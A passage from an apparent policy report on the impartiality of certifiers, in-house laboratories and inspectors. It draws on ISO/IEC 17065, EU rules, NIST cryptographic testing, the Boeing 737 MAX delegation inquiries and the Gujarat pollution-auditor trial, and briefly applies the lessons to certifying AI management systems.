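Clause 4.2.10 requires a cooling-off period for individuals. People who advised on a product may not review it or decide on its certificate "within a period specified by the certification body". A note gives two years as a common period. The certifier can therefore choose the length unless the certification scheme sets it, although the period should be long enough to protect impartiality. The EU's medical device rules fix the period at three years and apply it to the client as a whole.

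How far conflict of interest rules should go is still in dispute. Notified bodies for recreational boats complained that accreditation bodies had objected to assessors who had once worked as consultants in the boat sector, even if they had no connection to the manufacturer or boat being assessed. The notified bodies pointed out that accreditors had allowed this practice for 25 years. They argued that in such a small and specialised sector, the only alternative would be to recruit graduates with no experience.

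In its March 2026 answer to *Question 6.33*, European Accreditation largely supported the notified bodies but declined to discuss individual findings. Its "golden rule" is that nobody should assess the outcome of work they contributed to. For example, an engineer who advised on a rudder should not assess a boat that contains it, but general experience in the sector is not a conflict in itself. It added that only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the legal question, and that the stricter text applies where the law and the standard differ.

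This seems the right balance for products, because a rule that excluded everyone with industry experience would remove the assessors most likely to notice a serious defect. Failing to notice a problem can matter a great deal, as it did when auditors overlooked PIP's missing gel purchases.

### The mechanism for safeguarding impartiality

Clause 5.2 requires every certifier to have a "mechanism", usually a committee, that advises it on its impartiality policies, any tendency to let commercial considerations influence its work, and other matters that affect confidence in its certificates. A government authority or the owner of the certification scheme can also fill this role.

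The members of the impartiality mechanism must represent the interested parties in a balanced way, and the certifier's own staff count as a single interest. Members can include manufacturers, their customers, regulators and consumer organisations. European Accreditation's *Question 43.9 ISO/IEC 17065 Cl. 5.2.1 Person Mechanism for Impartiality* (2022) says it is "quite unlikely" that one person could make up the whole mechanism, even someone with authority to speak for several parties.

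A2LA, another American accreditation body, gives examples of what the members might discuss. They could conclude that a certifier's extra fee for faster decisions puts impartiality at risk, or they might learn that a laboratory used by the certifier had issued fraudulent test reports. A2LA also allows weighted votes. If the mechanism consists of two of the certifier's employees and one scheme owner, each employee's input can count for half, so that the employees do not outvote the scheme owner.

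If top management ignores the mechanism's input, its members have the right to inform authorities, the accreditation body or other stakeholders. This is the strongest power in clause 5.2 because it lets outsiders report a problem without the certifier's permission. But they must respect the confidentiality of information about the client and the certifier, which may limit what they can reveal.

The certifier also chooses whom to invite. Its clients can be members, and they may want certification to be impartial in general but lenient for their own products. Members do not need any particular expertise. European Accreditation's *Question 50.4 Competence criteria and evaluation for members of committee* (2025) says that accreditation bodies cannot require it and can only require the consultation to be demonstrably effective. A committee that meets once a year and reads a summary written by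 the certifier's management is unlikely to find many problems that management has missed or would rather not discuss.

### Separating evaluation from the decision

A certifier must also divide the work on each application. One or more people evaluate the product, for example by testing it or inspecting the factory. Then one or more people who took no part in the evaluation review all the information and results and decide whether to certify the product. The same person may both review and decide, so a certificate needs at least two people.

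ANAB requires the reviewer to have full information about the evaluation. A reviewer cannot accept an existing certificate or the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity in place of test results. But the separation between evaluator and reviewer applies only within a single application. Two engineers in a small certifier can therefore review each other's evaluations, which gives each a reason to go easy on the other.

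Separating the reviewer from the evaluator works best when the evaluator records a problem but plays it down, as PIP's auditors did. A careful reviewer with the full file could have overruled them. Separation helps much less with problems the evaluator never writes down, because the reviewer normally works from the file and does not visit the factory. Clauses 4.2 and 5.2 also do not require auditors to be rotated, so they do little to prevent the closeness that developed between PIP and its auditors.

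### An example: the certifier's sister company

Suppose a company called Alva certifies automatic gates, and its sister company, Alva Advice, helps manufacturers comply with safety rules. A gate maker pays Alva Advice to redesign the sensor that stops a gate from closing on a child, and then asks Alva to certify the gate.

Redesigning the sensor is consultancy, so Alva could not have done it itself. Whether Alva Advice may do it for one of Alva's clients depends on who controls Alva Advice. If Alva owns most of its shares, clause 4.2.6 prohibits the advice. If a holding company owns both firms and Alva has no authority over Alva Advice, the definition of organisational control does not appear to cover the relationship.

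European Accreditation took a stricter view of a similar case in *Question 34.1 Interpetation of Organizational Control* (2017). Two people owned all the shares in both a certifier and a company that provided the service it certified. The committee reasoned that these owners had full authority over the certifier and should be "considered as being the CB" (certification body). Their other company was therefore under the certifier's control and could not provide the service.

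The same reasoning would rule out Alva Advice's work if two people owned both Alva companies. It less clearly applies to a large group with a holding company. ANAB's guidance assumes that a consultancy can belong to the same family of companies as a certifier if it meets additional requirements. Clause 4.2.8 would also have little to regulate if common ownership always amounted to control.

Assume that Alva's accreditation body accepts the two companies as separate. Alva may then certify the gate under ISO/IEC 17065, with several safeguards:

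- Alva's managers, reviewers and decision-makers stay out of Alva Advice's business, and nobody from Alva Advice helps to run Alva or takes part in its reviews and decisions.
- An engineer who moves from Alva Advice to Alva does not review or decide on the gate during the cooling-off period.
- The companies do not sell advice and certification as a package or hint that one makes the other easier.
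- Alva records the relationship as a risk and informs its impartiality mechanism of the steps it has taken to reduce it.

The shared name is probably acceptable. European Accreditation's *Question 47.1* (2024) concludes that, for management system certifiers, a common group name does not by itself amount to joint marketing if the certifier does not control the other company, though the certifier still has to analyse the risk. A joint tender would be riskier. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Considerations for Procurement of Consultancy Services and Conformity Assessment Services* warns that one contract for both services may jeopardise the certifier's accreditation and invalidate the client's certificate.

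ISO/IEC 17065 does not require Alva to wait before certifying a product on which its sister company, Alva Advice, has advised. Alva Advice could finish the sensor on Friday and the gate maker could apply to Alva on Monday. This is the weakest point in the arrangement, because Alva's reviewer might hesitate to reject a design that the group has just charged a client for. If Alva were a notified body, product law might forbid the arrangement, as the medical device rules would.

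An accreditation body would probably begin with the ownership records, the lists of directors and staff, and Alva's risk analysis. It would also check the gate maker's certification file to see who handled the evaluation, review and decision. The *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021) from IAS, a third American accreditation body, has the assessor mark every requirement twice, once after reading the certifier's documents and once on site. During a visit, the assessor could compare the two companies' client lists and ask whether they share offices.

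The assessor may also want records from Alva Advice, which is not accredited. Standards Malaysia's *Relationship Between Certification Bodies and Consultancy* (2020) expects certifiers to allow "carefully limited audit trails" into a related company's records, and wider ones if there is evidence of earlier failures. Under its definition, a body can be related even without organisational control, through a common director, a shared name or even an informal understanding, if that link creates an interest in the outcome of an assessment.

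Even so, an accreditation body could easily miss the sensor contract. Accredia, which routinely checks certifiers' revenue, says it is "almost impossible" to identify a certifier's side services from the accounts it receives. Its assessors may look at invoices but cannot carry out a tax audit. They also rely on evidence such as what a certifier advertises on its website. If both Alva companies did not disclose the contract, the gate maker would be the most likely source of information, but it has no reason to complain about a certificate it received.

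### Certifiers of management systems, including those for AI

Bodies that certify management systems work under ISO/IEC 17021-1. This standard resembles ISO/IEC 17065 because ISO (2005) wrote common clauses on impartiality for its conformity assessment standards, but it is stricter about consultancy.

| Issue | ISO/IEC 17065 | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy by the certifier | Not allowed for clients, on the certified product | Not allowed for anyone, on management systems |
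| Client took advice from a related company | Separate staff; no fixed waiting period | Two-year wait as a recognised safeguard |
| Staff who advised the client | Certifier or scheme sets the period; covers review and decision | Two-year wait as a recognised safeguard; covers audits too |
| Outside views on impartiality | Formal mechanism with balanced interests | Balanced consultation; a committee is optional |

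The ban on management system consultancy also covers subjects for which the certifier has no accreditation. According to Accredia, European Accreditation's committee decided that a body accredited to certify quality and environmental management could not offer consultancy on occupational safety management. ISO/IEC 17065 has no equivalent rule, perhaps because it covers products as different as toys and steel beams, and advice on one rarely affects the other.

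The standard for certifiers of AI management systems is ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1. A certifier that helped an AI developer write its risk assessment procedures would break the ban on consultancy, whether or not the developer was a client. If a related company wrote the procedures, the usual safeguard would be for the certifier to wait two years before certifying the developer. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI work and does not establish that a particular model is safe, much as TÜV Rheinland's approval of PIP's quality system did not establish what was in the implants.

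### The revision of ISO/IEC 17065

ISO is making small revisions to ISO/IEC 17065. National members voted on a draft amendment between August and October 2025. According to *EN ISO/IEC 17065:2012/prA1* (2025), a summary by the standards shop iTeh, the draft updates terms and references, refines the definition of objectivity to focus on freedom from bias, and replaces "preventive actions" with a process for dealing with risks and opportunities.

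ISO's members later voted to publish a consolidated edition instead of a separate amendment, according to the Japanese Standards Association's July briefing, *令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会* (JSA, 2026). The German standards institute, DIN (2026), opened the final draft for public comment until 28 October. None of the changes in these summaries would limit how much a certifier can depend on one client or introduce a fixed waiting period after a sister company gives advice.

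### Supervision by accreditation bodies

Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 sets the EU's rules against profit and competition in accreditation, including the limit of one national accreditation body per member state. Accreditation bodies work under ISO/IEC 17011, an international standard for organisations that assess certifiers, laboratories and inspection bodies.

Assessors from the accreditation body read a certifier's procedures and files. They also conduct witnessed audits, in which an assessor accompanies the certifier's auditors to a client and observes their work. European Accreditation's *FAQ EA Certification Committee* (2014) recommends choosing clients according to the size and complexity of their business, recent changes, earlier violations and problems in the certifier's files. First-time clients are another priority.

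Witnessing gives an accreditation body direct evidence of whether auditors ask hard questions and record what they find. But auditors are likely to be more careful than usual when they know someone is watching. PIP's staff behaved well during announced visits for the same reason. An accreditation body can partly correct for this by comparing the witnessed audit with reports from audits of similar clients that it did not witness. If the auditors find six problems in front of an assessor and none at five comparable factories, the accreditation body has good reason to investigate.

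Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another. According to the European Commission (2013), European Accreditation manages these peer evaluations in Europe, and similar organisations do so in other regions. IAF (2025) announced that the regional organisations would keep this role after IAF merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation. Evaluators from other countries have less reason to protect a national accreditation body than its own government might. But they know that colleagues from the same network will evaluate their own organisation in turn, which could make them reluctant to set a precedent that might be used against it.

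If a certifier fails to meet ISO/IEC 17065, its accreditation body can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. European Accreditation discusses the duty under ISO/IEC 17011 to publish such measures. Either measure is a severe penalty for a certifier whose business depends on accreditation. It can also hurt clients who did nothing wrong, because their certificates may lose value or they may have to find another certifier. An accreditation body may therefore prefer to ask a large certifier for corrections rather than suspend it, even if the evidence is strong.

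### Whether fees make accreditation bodies lenient

Accreditation bodies sell assessments to the organisations they supervise, and some are open about this. UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* addresses the bodies UKAS accredits as "customers", and A2LA ends its explanation of the impartiality mechanism with an invitation to request a quote. This language is not evidence of how well either body supervises.

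The EU's monopoly rule removes the most obvious pressure on an accreditation body, because a certifier that dislikes a finding cannot take its fees to a rival. The ban on profit means that no shareholders gain when more bodies are accredited. American certifiers can choose between accreditors, since ANAB, A2LA and IAS all accredit under ISO/IEC 17065. The European approach is better designed on this point, but an accreditation body still pays salaries from fees and might not replace the income it would lose by withdrawing a large certifier's accreditation. A monopoly also leaves certifiers and the public with no alternative if the national body is slow or careless.

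The available evidence does not settle how much these incentives matter. In the dispute over boat assessors, accreditation bodies applied impartiality rules strictly, perhaps more strictly than the law requires, to organisations that pay them. In the "recognised consultants" case, an accreditation body also questioned a certifier's practice. But cases like these become public because a certifier objects or an accreditation body asks for guidance. A certifier that benefits from leniency would keep quiet, so published disputes are likely to make supervision look stricter than it is.

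Figures on sanctions would be more informative, but there do not appear to be any public statistics on how often accreditation bodies suspend or withdraw accreditation because a certifier was partial, or any study that compares their strictness with their dependence on fees. Notices of individual suspensions help little unless they give reasons, since a certifier can also lose its accreditation for lacking expertise or not paying fees. If accreditation bodies reported their findings by clause, outsiders could at least see how often they enforce clauses 4.2 and 5.2, and whether they are as strict with their largest customers as with their smallest.

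## Laboratories and inspectors that belong to the manufacturer

Most rules for notified bodies and certifiers try to keep the assessor outside the company whose products it assesses. Some regimes allow the assessor to be part of the company, but they usually limit what it may assess or require a check that the company does not control. These regimes are the closest precedents for AI developers that test their own models. The strongest evidence against them comes from aviation, where Boeing employees approved much of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US regulator. Two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people.

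### Accredited in-house bodies in the EU

Article R21 of Decision 768/2008/EC, which the UK's legislation archive reproduces in *Reference Provisions for Community Harmonisation Legislation for Products* (2020), requires an in-house body to be accredited and to form a separate and distinct part of the company. It must have reporting lines that ensure its impartiality and demonstrate that impartiality to the national accreditation body. The body and its staff may not design, make, supply, install, operate or maintain the products they assess, and the body may work only for its own company.

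This last condition keeps a manufacturer's laboratory from judging competitors' products or learning their secrets. But it also means that Article R21 requires the body to depend entirely on one company, which a commercial certifier with a single client would have to treat as a risk to its impartiality.

The article omits several safeguards that apply to notified bodies. It does not require liability insurance or forbid the company to tie assessors' pay to the results of their assessments. Accreditation partly makes up for the missing rule on pay, because the standard for inspection bodies prohibits pay that influences results. There is also less supervision. Member states do not notify in-house bodies to the Commission, so other countries have no chance to object to a weak one, and the notifying authority receives information about the accreditation only if it asks. The national accreditation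 body is therefore the main outside check.

EU law compensates by limiting what in-house bodies can do. It divides conformity assessment into standard procedures called modules, labelled A to H, and in-house bodies may take part in only four variants of these. Under modules A1 and C1, the body tests specific aspects of each product. Under A2 and C2, it checks products at random intervals. The manufacturer can use a notified body for this work instead, so, as Jacobs and colleagues note, these modules allow a third party but do not require one.

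Modules C1 and C2 cover only production, after a notified body has examined the product's design. An in-house body therefore never replaces a notified body's approval of a design. Under A1 and A2, no notified body examines the design, but lawmakers reserve those modules for products where they trust the manufacturer with the design. In-house bodies are an option only if the relevant product law adopts it, and that law can narrow it. The law on measuring instruments allows in-house bodies only under A2 and C2.

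A company that makes measuring glasses for bars, for example, could have its in-house body take glasses from the production line and check that they hold the marked volume. An outsider could repeat this simple measurement with any glass from a shop. In-house assessment is easiest to defend for products like this, because the company knows that others can check its results cheaply.

### User inspectorates for pressure equipment

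Article 16 of the EU's Pressure Equipment Directive sets a different rule for large industrial groups, such as chemical companies, that buy boilers, vessels and pipework for their own plants. A member state may let a group's own "user inspectorate" do work that would otherwise belong to a notified body. In return, the group may use the equipment only at sites it operates, and the equipment may not bear the CE marking. The group must also apply a common safety policy to the equipment's design, manufacture, inspection, maintenance and use.

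Article 25, in the chapter *Notification of Conformity Assessment Bodies*, sets independence rules that closely follow those for notified bodies, including the ban on consultancy.

| Issue | Accredited in-house body | User inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to | The manufacturer | A group that uses the equipment |
| Legal form | Separate part of the company | Legal person in its own right |
| Works for | Its own company only | Its own group only |
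| Modules | A1, A2, C1 and C2 | A2, C2, F and G |
| Where products may go | Anywhere in the EU | The group's own listed sites |
| Pay tied to results | No rule in Article R21 | Prohibited |
| Liability insurance | No rule in Article R21 | Required unless the group assumes liability |
| Outside approval | National accreditation body | Member state, which informs the Commission and other states |

User inspectorates have wider powers than in-house bodies. They examine and test individual pieces of equipment under modules F and G, and they also examine the design under module G. EU law limits the consequences of a mistake by allowing the equipment to be used only on the group's own sites.

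A group that operates a badly made boiler suffers the damage if it explodes, so it has a much stronger interest in safety than a company that only sells boilers. But a plant manager who loses money every day that a new unit stands idle may press the inspectorate to approve it quickly, and workers and neighbours bear part of the risk without having any say. The pay and consultancy rules are therefore useful even though the owner has something to lose.

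### Independence types in the standards for inspectors and laboratories

ISO/IEC 17020 is the international standard for inspection bodies. European accreditation bodies prefer it for checks on pressure equipment under module A2 and on recreational boats under A1, according to Jacobs and colleagues. Its 2012 edition sorted inspection bodies into three types by their independence:

- Type A bodies were independent of everyone involved with the inspected item.
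- Type B bodies were separate parts of an organisation that inspected only for that organisation and stayed out of design and manufacture.
- Type C bodies could belong to an organisation that designed or made the items and could also serve outside clients, if they kept inspection apart from their other duties.

A refinery's inspection department would typically have been type B, while a company that both installs and inspects fire alarms for its customers would have been type C.

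The edition published in March 2026 has only type A and "type non-A". ISO (2026) presents this as a simplification that reduces ambiguity, and European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* gives the same reason. Inspection bodies have three years to switch to the new edition, and the Irish accreditation body INAB has set a final deadline of March 2029.

The *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body, matches the requirements for non-A bodies to the old rules for type C, which were the loosest. The organisation must separate responsibility for inspection from its other activities. The same person may not inspect an item and also design, make, install or maintain it, although an inspection scheme can waive this rule if the results do not suffer. The non-A requirements do not include the stricter conditions for type B.

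Buyers therefore learn less from the new label than they did from the old ones. A dedicated department that inspects only for its parent company is now in the same category as an installer that checks its own work for paying customers. EU in-house bodies are less affected because Article R21 still imposes conditions close to those of type B, though accreditation bodies will presumably have to check those conditions separately. Countries that relied on the standard alone have lost those conditions unless they write them into their own schemes.

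The revision is more precise about type A. An inspection body cannot be type A if it belongs to a legal entity that makes or uses the inspected items or similar competing ones. If it only shares owners, directors or senior managers with such a company, it can still qualify as long as they cannot influence the outcome of an inspection. The standard sets no ownership percentage, so an accreditation body has to judge how much influence the owners actually have. NATA adds that a body can be type A for some inspections and non-A for others, so a client needs to ask about the specific activity.

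A manufacturer's laboratory can be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, on the same terms as a commercial one if it controls the threats to its impartiality. The standard does not classify laboratories by how independent they are. Accreditation shows that a laboratory is competent at particular tests, and a buyer who wants to know who owns the laboratory has to find out separately.

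### Cryptography tests that a government server marks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lets manufacturers test some of their own cryptography but does not let them judge the results. US and Canadian government agencies protect sensitive, unclassified information with cryptographic modules, which are hardware or software that performs encryption and related functions. Each module contains algorithms, the mathematical procedures for encryption. A manufacturer needs separate validations for the algorithms and for the module as a whole.

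*NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022) allows a manufacturer's own accredited laboratory to test algorithms. However, only a third-party laboratory may test complete modules or the entropy sources that supply the randomness encryption keys need.

An algorithm test has four steps:

1. The laboratory asks NIST's server for test vectors, which are inputs such as keys and messages.
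2. It runs these inputs through the manufacturer's implementation of the algorithm.
3. It sends the outputs back to the server.
4. The server compares the outputs with the correct ones, and NIST issues a validation if they match.

The manufacturer cannot choose easy inputs or excuse a wrong answer. Any competent laboratory testing the same code with the same inputs should get the same result, so there is little room for a biased opinion.

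NIST requires a manufacturer's laboratory to be independent within the company. Its manager, testers, cryptography expert and the person who signs its reports must be independent of product development. Nobody may test a product that they designed, coded or documented, or in which they have a financial interest. The company must separate testers physically and electronically from developers and consultants. The laboratory must also log who has access to each product, keep test records for five years and be able to reproduce its results.

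According to NIST's *Accessing the ACVTS*, a laboratory must successfully test each algorithm in a demonstration environment before it can use the server to test that algorithm for a real validation. A manufacturer's laboratory must also be fully accredited first. The whole process takes about two to four months.

A manufacturer that uses an outside laboratory may still run the tests itself. atsec's *First Commercial ACVP Testing with Regular Three-party Setup Completed* describes a project on Apple devices that involved 3,529 sets of test vectors. The manufacturer ran the tests, and atsec, a commercial laboratory, handled the exchanges with the manufacturer and with NIST. If the manufacturer runs the tests whether the laboratory is its own or an outside one, most of the protection comes from the server rather than from the laboratory's independence.

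However, the server receives only answers, not proof of which code produced them. A manufacturer could test one version and sell another, or use a reliable outside program to calculate the answers. Laboratories must therefore show that they ran the tests in the right operating environment, but they control the evidence for this. The server also cannot detect a hidden flaw if the answers to its questions are still correct.

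Tests of complete modules require more judgement. A laboratory may drill into a casing, try to remove a tamper-evident seal without leaving traces, or decide whether the manufacturer's documents describe the product accurately. For entropy sources, reviewers must assess the manufacturer's written justifications because no automated test covers every requirement. The more a result depends on judgement, the less willing NIST is to accept it from an employee of the manufacturer, though Moore and colleagues do not give this as the reason for requiring a third party.

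NIST also tests whether module laboratories notice faults. A new applicant receives a test module whose design or documentation may contain deliberate faults, and must find and report them. Accredited laboratories receive penalty points when reviewers find faults in their reports, and are suspended if they reach 12 points in two years. The auditors who overlooked PIP's missing gel purchases faced no comparable test or penalty. Planted faults can show whether an assessor notices problems, which ownership rules cannot do, but an assessor that reports faults in a test may still keep quiet about those in a real client's product.

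NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-162-2025* (December 2025) clarifies that a first-party laboratory is one that is part of the company that makes the product or under common control with it. Control generally means more than 50% of the shares or votes, or the power to appoint a majority of directors. A laboratory in which a manufacturer holds 40% might therefore not meet the definition, but it would hardly be independent of the manufacturer in the ordinary sense.

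### The FCC's ownership limits for laboratories

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a much lower threshold for a different purpose. Most phones, routers and other radio equipment need its authorisation before sale. For products that need certification, an accredited, FCC-recognised laboratory, which can belong to the manufacturer, tests the device, and a private certification body reviews the results.

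In May 2025 the FCC adopted an order titled *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities, and the Equipment Authorization Program*. It denies recognition to laboratories, certification bodies and laboratory accreditation bodies that are owned, controlled or directed by a "prohibited entity". Prohibited entities include companies on several US national security lists and the governments of countries that the US classes as foreign adversaries, such as China. If such an entity holds a direct or indirect stake of 10% or more in a laboratory, the laboratory is disqualified. Recognised organisations must also disclose every holder of 5% or more, so the FCC can see stakes approaching the limit.

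In September 2025 the FCC began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled. The order could eventually affect many more laboratories, since the FCC estimated that laboratories in China test about 75% of the electronics sold in the US. With the order, the FCC also asked for comments on extending the ban to other laboratories under the jurisdiction of foreign adversaries, whoever owns them.

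The FCC's ownership rule protects against hostile owners but does little about ordinary commercial conflicts of interest. An American phone maker's laboratory can still test its parent's phones, while an independent laboratory can lose recognition because a Chinese state investor owns 10% of it. But the approach is useful elsewhere, because a fixed ownership limit with compulsory disclosure is easier to enforce than a promise that owners have no influence. However, it will sometimes exclude a laboratory whose minority owner has never interfered.

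### The case for in-house assessors

Employees often know a product far better than any outsider could. An outside body can hire a specialist in flight controls, but it would struggle to find someone who understands a particular control system as well as the engineers who have worked on it for years. This matters most for new technology, where there are few experts and most work for the companies that develop it.

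In-house assessors also have better access to failed prototypes, internal test data and late design changes, and the company does not have to worry about leaking trade secrets. PIP's auditors saw the factory only on announced visits, whereas an in-house inspector would have been in the building every week. In-house assessors can raise a problem early, when it is still cheap to fix, and discuss solutions with designers more freely than a notified body can, although Article R21 stops them from doing the design work.

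Speed is another advantage of in-house laboratories and inspectors. In a draft guide to automating the validation of cryptographic modules, NIST (2026) warns that rapid innovation is outpacing the capacity of vendors, laboratories and validation authorities. In Europe, a shortage of notified bodies for medical devices also caused delays. Long queues harm safety when they hold up a security fix or a better device.

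Governments would also find it expensive to do all of this work themselves. In March 2019, the acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that ending delegation to industry would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Outside assessors might cost less, but they would need to hire many of the same engineers from the manufacturers.

Finally, manufacturers have strong reasons to find dangerous defects, because accidents expose them to lawsuits and lost sales.

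These arguments are strong on competence but much weaker on what happens after an employee finds a problem. At PIP, an in-house inspector would have worked for the founder who was committing the fraud. Better access helps the public only if the inspector can refuse approval, or report the problem outside the company, without losing pay or career prospects.

### How Boeing employees certified aircraft for the regulator

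The FAA must approve the design of every new airliner, and US law lets it delegate much of that work to private persons. It once appointed individual engineers at manufacturers, who reported directly to FAA staff. Since 2009, Boeing has instead held an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a unit of its own employees act for the FAA. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 employees had this role. Boeing selected and paid them, and they reported to company managers. The FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff.

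A manufacturer shows that its design meets the rules by following certification plans, each covering part of the aircraft. The FAA can keep a plan for its own engineers or delegate it. According to *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020), by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 plans by November 2016.

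Boeing's arrangement went much further than EU law allows for in-house bodies. Its delegates approved novel designs as well as checking finished products. Many were working engineers who were delegates only part-time, so they did not form a separate body in the sense of Article R21. Unlike NIST's algorithm tests, many of their decisions required judgement, for example about how quickly a pilot would react to a fault.

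### What inquiries into the 737 MAX found

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, false readings from that sensor activated MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

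During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The Inspector General found that FAA flight test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, which made the risk hard to recognise.

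After an 18-month investigation, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS in a 2012 simulator test. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Boeing employees acting as FAA delegates knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA.

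The committee also examined an alert that should have warned pilots when their aircraft's two sensors disagreed. Boeing found in 2017 that the alert did not work on most of the aircraft, and planned to wait until 2020 to fix it. A delegate agreed to the delay, and Boeing did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

Some of the concealment did not involve delegates. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the US Department of Justice that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on pilot training. The pilots were dealing with the FAA on Boeing's behalf, and they might have given an independent assessor the same misleading account. But delegates had access to the real test results, which was supposed to be the main benefit of using them.

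The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegates and linked them to conflicting priorities within the company. In Boeing's own survey of its delegates in November 2016, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House committee. In 2021, after the crashes, the FAA questioned a small sample of 32 delegates, and about a third described pressure or obstacles to speaking openly.

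Surveys like these measure perceptions and cannot show how often pressure changed a decision. They also do not compare delegates with inspectors at independent firms, who may feel pressure to keep their clients. But doing a delegate's job properly requires refusing a superior or colleague, so it is worrying if more than a quarter fear the consequences of even reporting pressure.

The regulator's own staff were also open to the manufacturer's influence. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their technical experts after Boeing objected, including one about protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. Moving a decision from the company to a public authority removes the employment tie, but a large manufacturer that needs an answer quickly and has more engineers to argue its case can still influence the decision.

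### The 2020 reform and the return of some powers

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve delegates individually and assign its own safety advisers to them. The Act protects delegates' right to communicate with the FAA and imposes civil penalties on supervisors who interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the aircraft without the pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate approval of a new critical design feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

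The reform kept delegation but tried to give the delegate a second loyalty that the employer could not easily override. Its success depends on how the company treats these employees day to day. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that reduced opportunities for interference, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions on salary and the ranking of employees for furloughs. EU law prohibits notified bodies from tying pay to assessment results, but even under such a rule a manager can punish an employee in a routine pay review without mentioning any assessment.

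The FAA also took back the final approval of individual aircraft. Each new airliner needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery, and Boeing's delegates used to issue most of them. The FAA itself began issuing all certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production defects. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing had failed to reinstall four bolts. The FAA had issued that aircraft's certificate the previous autumn. Its inspectors had no financial interest in the delivery, but, as in the PIP case, their inspection did not reach the defect, because the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts were missing.

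In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for three years. From 29 September 2025 it also let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time observing production. The alternating weeks also let the FAA compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's delegates. If the delegates consistently find fewer problems in similar aircraft from the same factory, the FAA will have evidence of leniency that it lacked before the crashes.

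## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays auditors

The evidence on outside assessors whom the client chooses and pays comes from a randomised trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, and it is stronger than the evidence on Boeing's delegates. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors working under the usual arrangement with auditors whom the polluting plant could neither choose nor pay. Independent engineers then repeated some of the measurements so the researchers could check the auditors' reports.

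### How audits worked before the trial

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, because inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator.

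The scheme had strong formal safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification with the regulator every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, a stricter limit than the EU's rotation of lead auditors for medical devices. The regulator could also decertify a firm for inaccurate reports and void its reports on other plants.

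Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Plants that stayed in the old system during the trial reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator barely reviewed the reports because it considered them unreliable. Industry went to court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not follow up on them.

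### The design of the trial

The trial covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these audits, and it ran through 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a new system and left 240 in the old one as a control group. The new system had four parts:

- Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
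- A fixed fee from a central pool: auditors received 45,000 rupees per audit from money raised for the study, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Back-checks: staff of independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- A bonus for accuracy, in the second year only: the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

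Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), so the researchers could compare how the same firm behaved under two sets of incentives.

### What auditors reported and what plants emitted

False reports clustered just under the legal limits. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

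| System | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

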